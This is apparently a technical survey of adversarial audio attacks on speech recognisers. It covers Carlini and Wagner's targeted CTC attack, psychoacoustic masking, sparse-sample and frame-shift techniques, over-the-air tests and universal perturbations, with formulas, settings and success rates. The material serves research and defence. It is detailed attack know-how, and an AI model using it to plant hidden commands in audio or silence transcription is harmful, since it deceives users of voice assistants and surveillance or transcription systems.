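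In a two-directional network, the error signals in the backward chain of states travel from the first frame to the last. With the same weights, this chain contributes 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.15 at frame 2. The two chains' contributions then sum to zero, so altering that sound slightly would help frames 1 and 3 exactly as much as it harmed frame 2. A real state contains many numbers, so the attacker can usually find another change that affects one frame more than its neighbours. The conflict still makes the attack harder, because the noise has to do more than make one letter more likely.

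The gradient passes from the recurrent layer back through the three lower layers to the MFCCs. Each frame's coefficients feed up to 19 steps, so their gradients add up over those steps. The gradient then passes back through the cosine transform, the logarithms, the pitch bands and the spectrum to the audio samples. Earlier researchers had found it hard to optimise through this preprocessing. Carlini and Wagner's code reimplements DeepSpeech's MFCC calculation in TensorFlow, which can then differentiate it automatically.

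How far a sound's influence extends depends on the trained weights. Graves's textbook *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* measures this influence by computing the derivative of one output with respect to the inputs at every time step. In a bidirectional network for handwriting, the derivatives stayed large for about 100 steps on either side of the output. At DeepSpeech's frame rate, 100 steps would be two seconds, but handwriting is a poor guide to speech, and Carlini and Wagner did not measure these derivatives for DeepSpeech.

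### Why the attack changes the whole recording at once

Earlier work on hidden voice commands built new sounds from scratch instead of altering existing ones, and it generated the audio one frame at a time. Frame-by-frame generation suits DeepSpeech poorly because the CTC loss sums over alignments of the entire recording and so has no value for a single frame. In the bidirectional version, noise added near the end of a recording also changes the output at the beginning, so it could undo letters the attacker had already matched. Changing all the samples together lets the attacker use sound early in the recording to prepare the network's state for a later letter.

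The approach predates speech attacks. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) "unfolds" the network, writing out its repeated steps as one long network without loops. Ordinary calculus then gives the effect of each input step on each output step. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) avoids the unfolding. It treats the network as a system to steer, as in control engineering, and computes each altered input in constant time as the original input arrives. An attack on live audio would need a method like this, but the method cannot account for sound that has not arrived yet. A bidirectional network, which processes the audio both forward and backward, uses that later sound before it outputs its first letter.

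Carlini and Wagner's results all come from the bidirectional version of DeepSpeech. Their later code runs on version 0.4.1 and calls a function named BiRNN, short for bidirectional recurrent neural network. According to *Could not find unidirectional RNN*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, the function by then built a one-directional LSTM despite its name. The attack therefore does not depend on the model processing the audio backward as well as forward, although there are no figures on whether it needs more or less noise against a one-directional model.

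### Success rates and noise levels

For the main experiment, Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's dataset of sentences read aloud by volunteers. They chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each recording, excluding any too long for the recording. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The added noise had a mean loudness of −31 dB relative to the speech, a level at which its peak is 2.8% of the speech's peak. The abstract's statement that the altered audio is over 99.9% similar to the original probably refers to power, since 2.8% of the amplitude is about 0.08% of the power.

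The noise level varies widely around the average, with a 95% interval from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from about 18% of the speech's peak to 0.6%. A listener who could not detect the noise at −45 dB might well notice it at −15 dB.

Carlini and Wagner describe the perturbations as nearly inaudible and compare −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They ran no listening test but invited readers to judge the recordings themselves. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018), however, states that any human could tell that this first version of the attack had altered the audio. It offers no test either, and a decibel figure alone doesn't show whether listeners would notice the change.

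Each extra character in the target phrase requires about 0.1 dB more noise, but a given target is easier to reach when the original speech is longer. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel out, though Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this with statistical significance.

One attack took about an hour on a single NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Running ten attacks in parallel cut the time to a few minutes each, plus some individual fine-tuning at the end. This is fast enough to prepare a file in advance but too slow to alter a conversation as it happens.

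### The second stage: pushing only the frames that are wrong

Minimising the CTC loss adds unnecessary noise to strengthen symbols that the recogniser already gets right. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the recogniser outputs "ABCX". Only the X needs to change, but lowering the CTC loss also makes the A more A-like.

They had met the same problem in image recognition, and their solution there, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), was a margin loss. For one frame it is

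ℓ = max(best other token − target token, 0)

The loss is positive while some other token is more probable than the target token, and falls to zero once the target is at least as probable as every other token. Raising the target's probability further does not reduce the loss.

The audio paper reverses the two terms, giving the target minus the best other token. This must be a misprint, since minimising that version would weaken the target where it already scores highest and have no effect where another token scores higher. The 2016 paper has the terms in the right order.

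The margin loss requires a target for every frame, and a sentence does not supply one. Trying every alignment would take far too long, so the attack has two stages. The first is the CTC attack already described. The attacker then notes the most likely symbol in each frame of the resulting recording and fixes that sequence as the alignment π. The second stage starts from the first stage's noise and solves

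minimise ‖δ‖² + Σ over frames i of cᵢ · ℓᵢ(x + δ, πᵢ), subject to dBₓ(δ) < τ

The comparison below shows the two losses for the target "bb" in the three-frame example. The CTC push measures how strongly the attack pushes the network's raw output for the target symbol upward.

| | Target symbol | Best other symbol | Part of the CTC loss | CTC push on target | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
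| Frame 1 | b, 0.1 | a, 0.6 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Frame 2 | blank, 0.4 | a or b, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Frame 3 | b, 0.7 | blank, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.58 | | 0.5 |

The CTC loss pushes all three frames, while the margin loss pushes only frame 1. But because the network is recurrent, noise that raises b's score in frame 1 can also change the scores in frame 2 and let another symbol overtake the blank. Frame 2's loss then becomes positive, and the attack starts correcting that frame too.

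The paper's formula uses probabilities, but its text later calls the loss "logit-based", which would mean it compares the network's raw outputs. The 2016 paper lists both versions. With raw outputs, the loss in frame 1 would be ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and the loss in the other two frames would still be zero. The choice changes how strongly the loss pushes, but not which frames it pushes.

Each frame also has its own weight cᵢ, because some characters are harder to force than others. A single weight c would have to be large enough for the hardest character, so the attack would add more noise than necessary at the easy ones. With separate weights, only the difficult frames get a large value. Carlini and Wagner do not explain how they set these weights. In their earlier image attack, they used a modified binary search to find the single weight.

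The second stage lowered the mean loudness of the noise from −31 dB to −38 dB on the same 100 recordings, which cuts the noise's peak by more than half. In Carlini and Wagner's earlier image attacks, the choice of loss changed the distortion by a factor of three or more.

The quieter noise reliably produces the target only under greedy decoding, because the margin loss only makes the target's token the most probable one in each frame. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original text but did not match it exactly. The three-frame example shows how this can happen. If the attack changes frame 1 to 0.34 for a, 0.36 for b and 0.30 for the blank, and leaves the other frames alone, the margin loss is zero and greedy decoding returns "bb". But "bb" still has only one alignment, with a probability of 0.36 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.10. The five alignments of "ab" add up to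 0.32, so a decoder that sums over all alignments still returns "ab", as it did before the attack.

Later researchers have mostly kept the first stage. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), which tests a defence, formulates the Carlini and Wagner attack as minimising noise energy plus a weighted loss for the target phrase, with a cap on the largest noise sample. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) runs the CTC version on DeepSpeech to test whether the noise also disguises who is speaking. Nafez and colleagues set the margin loss aside because it is undefined for transcripts of varying length, although fixing an alignment, as the second stage does, removes that problem. When a recent paper reports results for "the Carlini and Wagner attack", −31 dB is therefore a better guide to the original performance than −38 dB.

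### Fifty characters per second

CTC allows at most one character per frame, which limits DeepSpeech to 50 characters per second. Someone speaking 150 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, produces only 15 characters per second.

In one recording from Carlini and Wagner's slides, the speaker says "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" (50 characters). DeepSpeech transcribes the altered version as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "it was the best of times" to "it was the epoch of incredulity". That passage has 164 characters, so it needs more than three seconds of audio even at DeepSpeech's maximum output rate.

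The attack also works at the limit of one character per frame, with a mean loudness of −18 dB. At that density the target text has only one possible alignment, so the attacker can skip the search for an alignment and apply the margin loss from the start, but cannot choose where to place the letters. With an ordinary sentence, the attack can put each letter at the frame that needs the least noise and fill the remaining frames with blanks.

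The attack also has to change the output every 20 milliseconds, although neighbouring steps share 18 of their 19 input frames. Graves, Fernández and their colleagues observed that trained CTC networks usually output isolated spikes separated by blanks, so an output with no blanks is far from normal.

The distortion of −18 dB is roughly what we would expect if each extra character adds 0.1 dB. Filling a four-second recording takes 200 characters instead of perhaps 50, and the extra 150 would raise the average distortion by 15 dB, from −31 dB to −16 dB. This is only a rough check, because the two experiments used different losses.

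Texts with doubled letters cannot reach 50 characters per second, because each double needs an extra frame for the blank between its two letters. A text of n characters with d doubled letters therefore needs at least n + d frames. "Bookkeeper" has ten letters and three doubles, so it needs at least 13 frames, or 0.26 seconds, which limits it to about 38 characters per second. The Dickens passage has two doubles, both in "foolishness", and needs at least 166 frames. This limit comes from the rule that turns frames into text, so adding more noise cannot overcome it.

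### Music and silence

The starting audio does not have to contain speech. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and used sentences from Common Voice as targets. In one published example, DeepSpeech produces no text for a four-second clip of a Bach cello suite, but transcribes the altered version as "speech can be embedded in music".

These attacks took 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and the perturbation's mean loudness was −20 dB. Carlini and Wagner call this distortion "slightly larger", but the noise peaks about three and a half times as high as it does at −31 dB. The perturbation has to supply every letter of the target because the original audio has no speech sounds to reuse.

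Making DeepSpeech output nothing is much easier. Targeting the empty text already works, but Carlini and Wagner improved on it slightly by accepting spaces as well as blanks. The loss for each frame is then

max(best letter − best of blank and space, 0)

The paper also prints this loss with its terms reversed. The attack could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence by adding noise below −45 dB, which is under 0.6% of the speech's peak amplitude.

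The isolated spikes in CTC output probably explain much of the difference. If most frames already favour the blank, the attacker needs to change only the few that contain letters. Each of those frames can become either a blank or a space, and the noise does not have to create any new letters.

Silencing also helps explain why long recordings make better starting points. They contain more sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that nearly spells the target. Going by spelling alone, removing five letters from "the delicate" leaves "the cat". With a short recording, the attacker has fewer sounds to choose from and must use the noise to create the missing ones.

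The published attack computes new noise for each recording and needs the complete recording first. It therefore could not work in the hypothetical device described in The Gradient, which would hum quietly in a room and make surveillance software detect only silence.

### Why a single step fails

In image recognition, the single step of the fast gradient sign method is often enough because the networks behave almost linearly near the original image. Carlini and Wagner found that on DeepSpeech the method can cause untargeted errors but is ineffective for targeted attacks. They attribute this to the MFCC calculation and the many rounds of LSTM, which both make the output a strongly non-linear function of the audio samples.

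Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from an original recording, one in the direction given by the sign method and the other towards a successful attack found by the iterative method. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster in the sign method's direction, but it soon levelled off, while along the other line it kept falling until it reached the target. In the IEEE workshop version of their paper, the plot extends to a distortion of 3,000, measured as the square root of the noise energy. Spread evenly over a four-second recording, that is a change of about 12 units per sample on a scale that runs to 32,768. Even a change this small is too large for the gradient at the original recording to remain reliable.

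In the same plot, the transcript became correct only when the loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the target text, which is enough for a correct transcript if every other candidate is even less likely. The recogniser can therefore output the target well before the CTC loss is minimised, and lowering the loss further requires more noise.

CTC probably adds another obstacle for single-step attacks, though Carlini and Wagner do not discuss it. At the start, no alignment of the target is much more likely than the others, so the first gradient averages over many alignments and pushes the same letter at several different frames. A single-step attack can use only this average. With repeated steps, one alignment can become more likely than the rest, and later gradients concentrate on it. Graves and colleagues observed this pattern during training,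 where the error signal was spread out at first and later gathered around the network's own predictions.

In the slides for their talk, Carlini and Wagner give as their key finding that most results on images also hold for audio with little modification. In the paper's conclusion, they stress that the near-linear behaviour of image networks does not hold for audio. Both statements fit the evidence, since the iterative attack carried over to audio but the single-step attack did not.

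### The price of surviving noise and compression

An attack that minimises the noise it adds ends up close to the point where the transcript changes back. Adding faint random noise to the altered recording destroys the target transcript, even when the same noise would not change the transcript of ordinary speech. Rounding the optimiser's fractional sample values to the whole numbers stored in an audio file can also destroy it. According to the slides, the attack had to include some random noise during the search so that the result would withstand this rounding.

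The margin loss makes the problem easy to see because it stops decreasing once the target's score ties with the highest other score. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how the image version handles this with a parameter κ, the lead the target must have before the loss stops decreasing. At κ = 0, any slight further change may restore the original label. The audio loss as published has no such parameter.

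To make recordings that withstand random noise, Carlini and Wagner aimed for a more confident output and used expectation over transformation. In this technique, the attacker lowers the average loss over many copies of the recording, each with different random noise, rather than the loss for one exact recording. The resulting recordings still produced the chosen sentence after random noise was added at −30 dB, about as loud as the average perturbation. This robustness required raising the perturbation's peak by roughly 10 dB, to about three times its original height.

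MP3 compression presents a different problem because the encoder rounds and discards parts of the sound, so it has no useful gradient. The attack runs the real encoder, feeds the decompressed audio to DeepSpeech and computes the gradient with respect to that audio. It then applies the gradient to the uncompressed samples as if compression had changed nothing. Individual steps may point the wrong way, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. To survive compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, with a peak more than five times as high. From the average of −31 dB, that would bring it to around −16 dB. Carlini and Wagner do not report how often either kind of hardened recording succeeded.

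None of Carlini and Wagner's recordings still worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Carlini and Wagner also left open whether one recording could fool several recognisers. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) cites later work which found that targeted attacks built by optimisation are unlikely to fool more than one.

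## Making the noise quieter and less fragile: masking, selected samples and frame shifts

Carlini and Wagner's noise spreads over the whole recording, including the pauses, where no speech covers it, and small changes to the audio can stop the recogniser from outputting the target sentence. Later attacks on recurrent recognisers reduced these weaknesses, but rarely both in the same recording.

### Hiding the noise under louder sounds

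A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby pitches inaudible, an effect known as masking. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. An attacker can add quite strong noise in the same places, as long as the speech around it is stronger.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with an attack on Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser. Kaldi's neural network gives each speech sound a probability in each frame, and a separate search through a dictionary and a grammar turns these probabilities into words. The attack computes MP3-style hearing thresholds for every frame and pitch, and a tolerance in decibels sets how far the noise may exceed them. At each step, the attack multiplies the gradient by factors between 0 and 1, which reach 0 where the noise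 has reached this limit.

The attacker must also decide which frames carry which sounds of the target. When Schönherr and colleagues divided the recording evenly among the sounds, with a tolerance of 20 dB, the WER against the target was 64%. Using Kaldi's own alignment tool, which searches for the best fit between the target and the existing speech, cut the WER to 36% and made the noise less audible. With looser settings, up to 98% of the attacks succeeded. In a listening test, 22 people transcribed altered and original recordings equally well, and none could make out the hidden sentence.

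Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) applied masking to attacks on a recurrent recogniser in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They attacked a LAS-type model in Lingvo, a Google software framework. This model has no per-frame output, so the attacker doesn't need an alignment. The loss is cross-entropy, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens.

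To find how much noise the speech can hide, the attack cuts it into windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measures the level at 1,025 frequencies in each. A file has no fixed playback volume, so the calculation sets the loudest component at 96 dB. The attack then looks for maskers, which are local peaks that a listener could hear in silence and that are the loudest component within half a Bark of their own frequency. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.

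A masker with level L at pitch b (in Bark) hides any sound below the threshold

T = L − 6.025 − 0.275·b − (drop with distance)

Towards lower pitches the drop is 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher pitches it is only 27 − 0.37·(L − 40) dB per Bark, for maskers above 40 dB. For an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, or 8.5 Bark, the formula gives:

| Pitch | Distance from the tone | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 45 dB |
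| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 72 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 1 Bark above | 59 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 2 Bark above | 47 dB |

Noise at 55 dB would be inaudible at 1,170 Hz but would exceed the threshold at 850 Hz by 10 dB. The overall threshold θ is the sum of the powers of all the individual thresholds and of the faintest level people can hear in silence. Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like sounds mask more strongly, so this simplification tends to make the adversarial noise quieter than it needs to be.

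The attack then minimises

cross-entropy(x + δ, t) + α · average over pitches of max(level of δ − θ, 0)

Noise below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however strong it is. Qin and colleagues computed the penalty from power instead of decibels because the logarithm made the optimisation unstable.

Minimising this sum from the start proved difficult, since the search had to fool the recogniser and push large noise under the threshold together. Qin and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages:

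1. Set α to 0 and look for small noise that produces the target, under a falling cap like Carlini and Wagner's. This takes 1,000 steps.
2. Start from that noise, remove the cap, set α to 0.05 and take 4,000 more steps. Every 20 steps, multiply α by 1.2 if the transcript matches the target. Every 50 steps, multiply it by 0.8 if the transcript does not match.

The longer interval after a failure gives the search time to find the target again before the penalty weakens.

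All 1,000 attacks on LibriSpeech recordings succeeded, with targets about as long as the original sentences. The same recogniser got only 58.6% of the clean recordings entirely right. A successful attack may still contain some noise above the threshold, because the formula only penalises such noise.

Listening tests are therefore the better evidence. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed control questions.

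| Listeners' answers | Clean audio | Carlini and Wagner's noise | Masked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

A victim rarely has the original for comparison, so the single-clip test is closest to a real attack. In that test, the difference between masked and clean audio was not statistically significant. When listeners could compare both versions, they chose the original two times out of three, so "imperceptible" is too strong for that case.

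A smaller study found masking less effective. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked a recurrent model from the SpeechBrain toolkit using a more detailed hearing model and a single optimisation loop. The attack produced the target transcription for 95.5% of the recordings, so separate stages aren't necessary. Their 25 listeners judged 36% of the masked clips to be clean, compared with 14% for ordinary attack noise and 82% for the originals.

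The masked noise in that study sounded cleaner than the ordinary noise, even though it was much stronger. Its average signal-to-noise ratio was 7.1 dB, against 22.7 dB for the ordinary noise, which means roughly 37 times as much noise power.

*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) applied a perceptual limit to DeepSpeech and its CTC loss, so the idea does not depend on the type of decoder. Researchers still use masked noise as a benchmark. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) used it to attack software that cleans up noisy speech. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) proposes a defence against masked noise for models that converse by voice.

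### Changing fewer samples and pushing the last wrong letter

Masking lets the attacker change every audio sample. In *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2020) changed only a random selection of samples. They selected 75% in their main experiment on DeepSpeech and as little as 5% in others.

Liu and colleagues justify this with the CTC formula, in which an attacker can change the factors for only some frames. But when the samples are selected at random, practically every frame contains some noise, because even at 5%, about 16 of the 320 samples in each step change. The experiments do show that an attack can work by changing far fewer samples than a recording contains, although they report that the success rate falls when the share becomes too small.

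The other half of the method makes better use of frame-by-frame output. Liu and colleagues tracked the edit distance, which counts the single-character changes that separate the current transcript from the target. Going from three remaining edits to none took 55% of the running time, and the last edit alone took 32%. By that point most of the recording already gives the right letters, and only a few samples still matter. When one edit is left, the attack does the following:

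1. It compares the transcript with the target and finds the wrong character.
2. It looks up which frames output that character in the current alignment.
3. It converts those frames into a stretch of audio and multiplies the noise there by 1.2.

Suppose the transcript is "open the doar" and the letter "a" comes from frames 60 to 62, counting from 0. At 320 samples per frame, this stretch runs from sample 19,200 to about sample 20,160, or 60 milliseconds. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the weight makes each step 20% larger here than elsewhere. The attack can still change the rest of the recording, so it can also use the surrounding sound.

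Carlini and Wagner's second stage has the same purpose, but it must start from a finished attack and keeps that attack's alignment. The weighting can begin earlier and follows the alignment as it changes. It also worked against beam search, whereas Carlini and Wagner's quieter noise was reliable only against greedy decoding.

Once the transcript matches the target, the attack cuts its step size by a fifth every 50 steps to avoid overshooting quieter solutions. Liu and colleagues also added a penalty on abrupt jumps between neighbouring samples of the altered audio. Compared with penalising only the energy of the noise, this lowered the relative loudness from −44.9 dB to −46.9 dB. They found that the result sounded noticeably better, but did not run a listening test.

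Liu and colleagues succeeded in all 100 of their attacks on Common Voice recordings, taking 251 seconds on average. They compare their results with Carlini and Wagner's published figures of an hour and −38 dB. The newer attack's peak noise is almost two thirds lower, but its speed advantage is less certain, because the older attack needed only a few minutes per recording when ten ran in parallel.

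Liu and colleagues tested how fragile the noise was by adding a random value to every sample and counting how many recordings still produced the target. The limits in the table are in units of the 16-bit scale.

| Attack | Up to ±5 | Up to ±15 | Up to ±30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| All samples, optimised under random noise of ±30 | 74% | 29% | 4% |
| 75% of samples | 42% | 18% | 6% |
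| 5% of samples | 71% | 40% | 27% |
| 75% of samples, optimised under random noise of ±30 | 85% | 30% | 9% |

Attacks that changed fewer samples survived more often. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged samples, which behave like ordinary speech. Another explanation is that changing fewer samples requires larger changes to each, which the same random noise disturbs less. They mention that changing a very small share of samples lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, but they do not give the noise level for the 5% version, so some of its advantage may come from louder adversarial noise.

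The test was also mild. Random noise of ±30 has a relative loudness of about −50 dB when the speech peaks at 10,000. Carlini and Wagner's hardened recordings, which had louder perturbations, remained adversarial under random noise at −30 dB.

*Adversarial Attack on Speech-to-Text Recognition Models* (Liu, Wan and Ding, 2019), an earlier version of the work, chose the samples by position for a different purpose. It proposed changing only the silence before or after the speech, so that the transcript would contain the original sentence plus a hidden command and the victim would still get a normal reply. When the researchers spoke double requests to Google Assistant, such as "airplane mode off and that's cool", it carried out the command and gave a friendly answer, but they did not try the attack itself on the assistant.

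### Noise fitted to the frame boundaries

Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) showed in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* that adding a few milliseconds of silence to the start of an altered recording can make an attack fail, even though every sample of the recording itself stays the same.

To see why, suppose a toy recogniser splits audio into frames of four samples with no overlap, and measures the energy of each frame as the sum of its squared samples. Suppose the attacker's noise is 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3.

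| Silence added in front | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0 | 36 | – |
| 2 samples | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 samples | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Adding two samples of silence changes the energy of every frame and removes the pattern of strong and weak frames. Adding four restores the pattern, one frame later. A steady vowel would hardly be affected, because its energy is much the same wherever the frames begin. In DeepSpeech, adding 160 samples of silence, or 10 milliseconds, shifts the frame boundaries by half a step. Dörr and colleagues found that a shift of this size changed the MFCCs of an altered recording more than those of the original.

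In a test on four recordings, Carlini and Wagner's attack made DeepSpeech 0.4.1 transcribe each one as its target phrase. Adding up to 800 samples of silence (50 milliseconds) left the transcripts as many as 30 edits away from targets of 22 to 51 characters. With 320 or 640 samples of silence, the frame boundaries fall in the same places in the recording as before, and the attacks worked again.

That recovery is also evidence that the noise depended far more on the exact contents of the frames than on the recurrent network's exact starting state. After 320 or 640 samples of silence, the network has processed one or two extra frames before it reaches the speech, so its state is no longer the one the attacker planned for, but the noise still worked. However, two silent frames change the network's history only slightly.

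The LAS model in Lingvo has the same weakness, with a period of 512 samples. Dörr and colleagues tested recordings that Qin and colleagues had optimised to survive simulated room echoes. Shifting the recordings made without masking weakened the attack only slightly, probably because an echo already contains delayed copies of the sound. The attack weakened more when masking had been used.

An attacker who plays audio to a microphone cannot control the shift. At 16 kHz, one sample lasts about 62 microseconds, and sound travels only 2.1 centimetres in that time. The attacker also does not know exactly when the device will start recording.

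Dörr and colleagues therefore varied the cuts while computing the noise. At each step they drew a random number R from 1 to 320, then put 320 − R zeros before the recording and R zeros after it. They computed the gradient for the padded file, discarded the part that belonged to the zeros and applied the rest to the noise. After N steps, the expected number of different shifts is

320 · (1 − (319/320)^N)

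which comes to about 306 of the 320 possible shifts after 1,000 steps.

With this training, three of the four recordings produced the exact target at every shift, and the fourth was never more than one character off. The earlier noise was fitted to the frame boundaries only because they stayed the same throughout optimisation, and the attack could succeed without that fit.

The padding moves the speech and the noise together. When an attacker plays noise over live speech, the noise also shifts relative to the speech, which this training does not cover. *GhostPrefix* (2026) notes that most attacks that add noise to speech still assume the two are aligned. Its attack instead places a short sound before the speech.

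### Playback through the air

None of these refinements made targeted attacks reliable through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Training on shifts brought all four of Dörr and colleagues' transcripts closer to their targets, but the most improved one was still 17.6 edits away from a target of 29 characters. In simulated rooms, Qin and colleagues reached the exact target about 63% of the time without masking and 50% with it, but they acknowledge that these recordings do not fully work in real rooms. Ettenhofer and colleagues, also without masking, measured a WER against the target of 37% in simulation and 95% in a real office. Their only exact matches, 8.4% of attempts, came after they had tuned the simulated echo to that office. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) attacked Kaldi and got at best five of 20 recordings to work in a real room, and none when they added hearing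 thresholds at the same setting. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) found that partial masking instead improved the attack on wav2vec 2.0, which has per-frame CTC output but no recurrent layers. Successes rose from none of ten playbacks to four, the WER fell from 44% to 9%, and the noise became less audible, though listeners could still hear it. Without random time shifts during the optimisation, only one masked playback in ten succeeded. Ten playbacks of one recording is a small sample. The masked attack also took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one, so the longer optimisation may explain the improvement better than the masking does.

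## One noise for every recording: universal attacks on CTC, RNN-T and LAS models

Carlini and Wagner's attack and its refinements need the complete recording in advance, and then minutes or hours of computation. A universal perturbation avoids both because the attacker computes one noise on a collection of sample recordings and can then add it to any speech, including live speech. But the attacker can't fit the noise to the words, so the same noise has to work wherever the sounds and pauses fall.

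### Why the image method does not fit speech

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations for images in 2017. Their algorithm builds the noise by going through a set of training images one at a time. If the current noise does not change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the nearest decision boundary, so that the classifier picks another label. It adds this change to the noise and clips the total to the permitted size. After enough passes, the noise changes the label of most images, including new ones.

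The procedure also works on sound as long as the system gives each clip a single label. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues used it against audio classification networks in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019). They also devised a second method that minimises one penalty function over a batch of clips and works better when the attacker has few clips to learn from.

Neekhara and colleagues point out that a speech recogniser makes a decision in every frame, so it has decision boundaries in every frame. DeepSpeech uses 50 frames per second, so a five-second recording has 250 frames. In each one, the network can switch to any of 28 other symbols, which gives 7,000 ways to change a single frame. Crossing the nearest boundary is rarely useful, because changing one frame may alter one letter, or nothing if the frame was one of several repeats. Neekhara and colleagues set a threshold of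 a CER above 0.5, so a 60-character sentence needs more than 30 edits. The image method offers no way to find the smallest change that moves so many frames together.

### The untargeted algorithm

Neekhara and colleagues kept the outer loop of the image method and replaced the search inside it:

1. Start with a noise v that is zero everywhere.
2. Take the next training recording x and transcribe x + v. If the result differs from the recogniser's transcript of the clean recording by a CER above 0.5, leave v alone and go on to the next recording.
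3. Otherwise, search for an extra noise r that lowers c·‖r‖² − CTC-loss(x + v + r, C(x)), where C(x) is the clean transcript. Each step moves every sample of r by 5 units according to the sign of the gradient, then clips v + r to between −ε and ε.
4. Stop once the CER passes 0.5, and replace v with v + r.
5. After each pass through the training set, test v on other recordings. Make another pass if the success rate is still too low.

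Step 3 uses the CTC ascent that Cisse and colleagues compared with Houdini, and adds a penalty on the size of each correction. The penalty should also help keep a correction for one recording from undoing the noise's effect on the others. The attacker needs no correct transcripts because the algorithm uses the recogniser's own transcripts of the clean recordings.

Neekhara and colleagues computed the noise on 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, with c = 0.5. The noise lasts 150,000 samples, or about nine seconds. They trimmed it for shorter recordings and padded it with zeros for longer ones. The dataset then held 400,000 recordings totaling 582 hours, an average of just over five seconds each, so the noise usually covered all the speech.

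They tested each noise on recordings that had not been used to create it, with DeepSpeech and a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional design with no recurrent layers.

| Largest noise sample (ε) | Relative loudness | Success, DeepSpeech | Mean CER, DeepSpeech | Success, WaveNet | Mean CER, WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −42 dB | 56% | 64% | – | – |
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 82% | 27% | 37% |
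| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 95% | 31% | 40% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 111% | 42% | 47% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 107% | 63% | 60% |

The quietest noise peaks at 0.8% of the speech's peak and still ruins more than half the transcripts. (The paper gives 65% in its text but 56% in its table.) Success rates on the 5,000 training recordings were at most about three percentage points higher, so the noise generalizes to other recordings. Random noise with the same peak did far less damage. A mean CER above 100% shows that the noise makes DeepSpeech insert letters.

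At −32 dB, the noise is about as loud as Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation, but each of theirs made the model output a sentence the attacker chose and worked on only one recording.

The WaveNet results suggest that part of the weakness does not depend on recurrence, because a noise computed on a recurrent network also caused errors in a convolutional one. But the quieter versions transferred much less well. The comparison with random noise was done on DeepSpeech, not WaveNet, so ordinary sensitivity to noise may have caused some of WaveNet's errors.

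### How much the fixed noise gives up

*Hearing the Unspoken* tests both a fixed noise and noise computed for each recording against wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer with CTC output. Each attack could disturb only a three-second window, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. The fixed noise raised the WER from 2% to between 10% and 19%, depending on where the window fell, while white noise at the same level changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points.

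Across the twelve window positions, the fixed noise averaged 13.3%. Projected gradient descent, which used the whole recording and its correct transcript, averaged 13.5%, so knowing the speech gave almost no advantage here. However, the descent ran for only 40 steps, while Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for thousands.

The experiment's main attack is designed for live speech. It records the first seconds, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a noise from both the recording and the prediction. Prediction and generation together take about two thirds of a second. When the noise started half a second or a second after the recording ended, the WER averaged 18.1%, compared with 13.1% for the fixed noise. The much higher figure of 35.6% comes from a set-up with no delay, which is impossible given the measured computing time.

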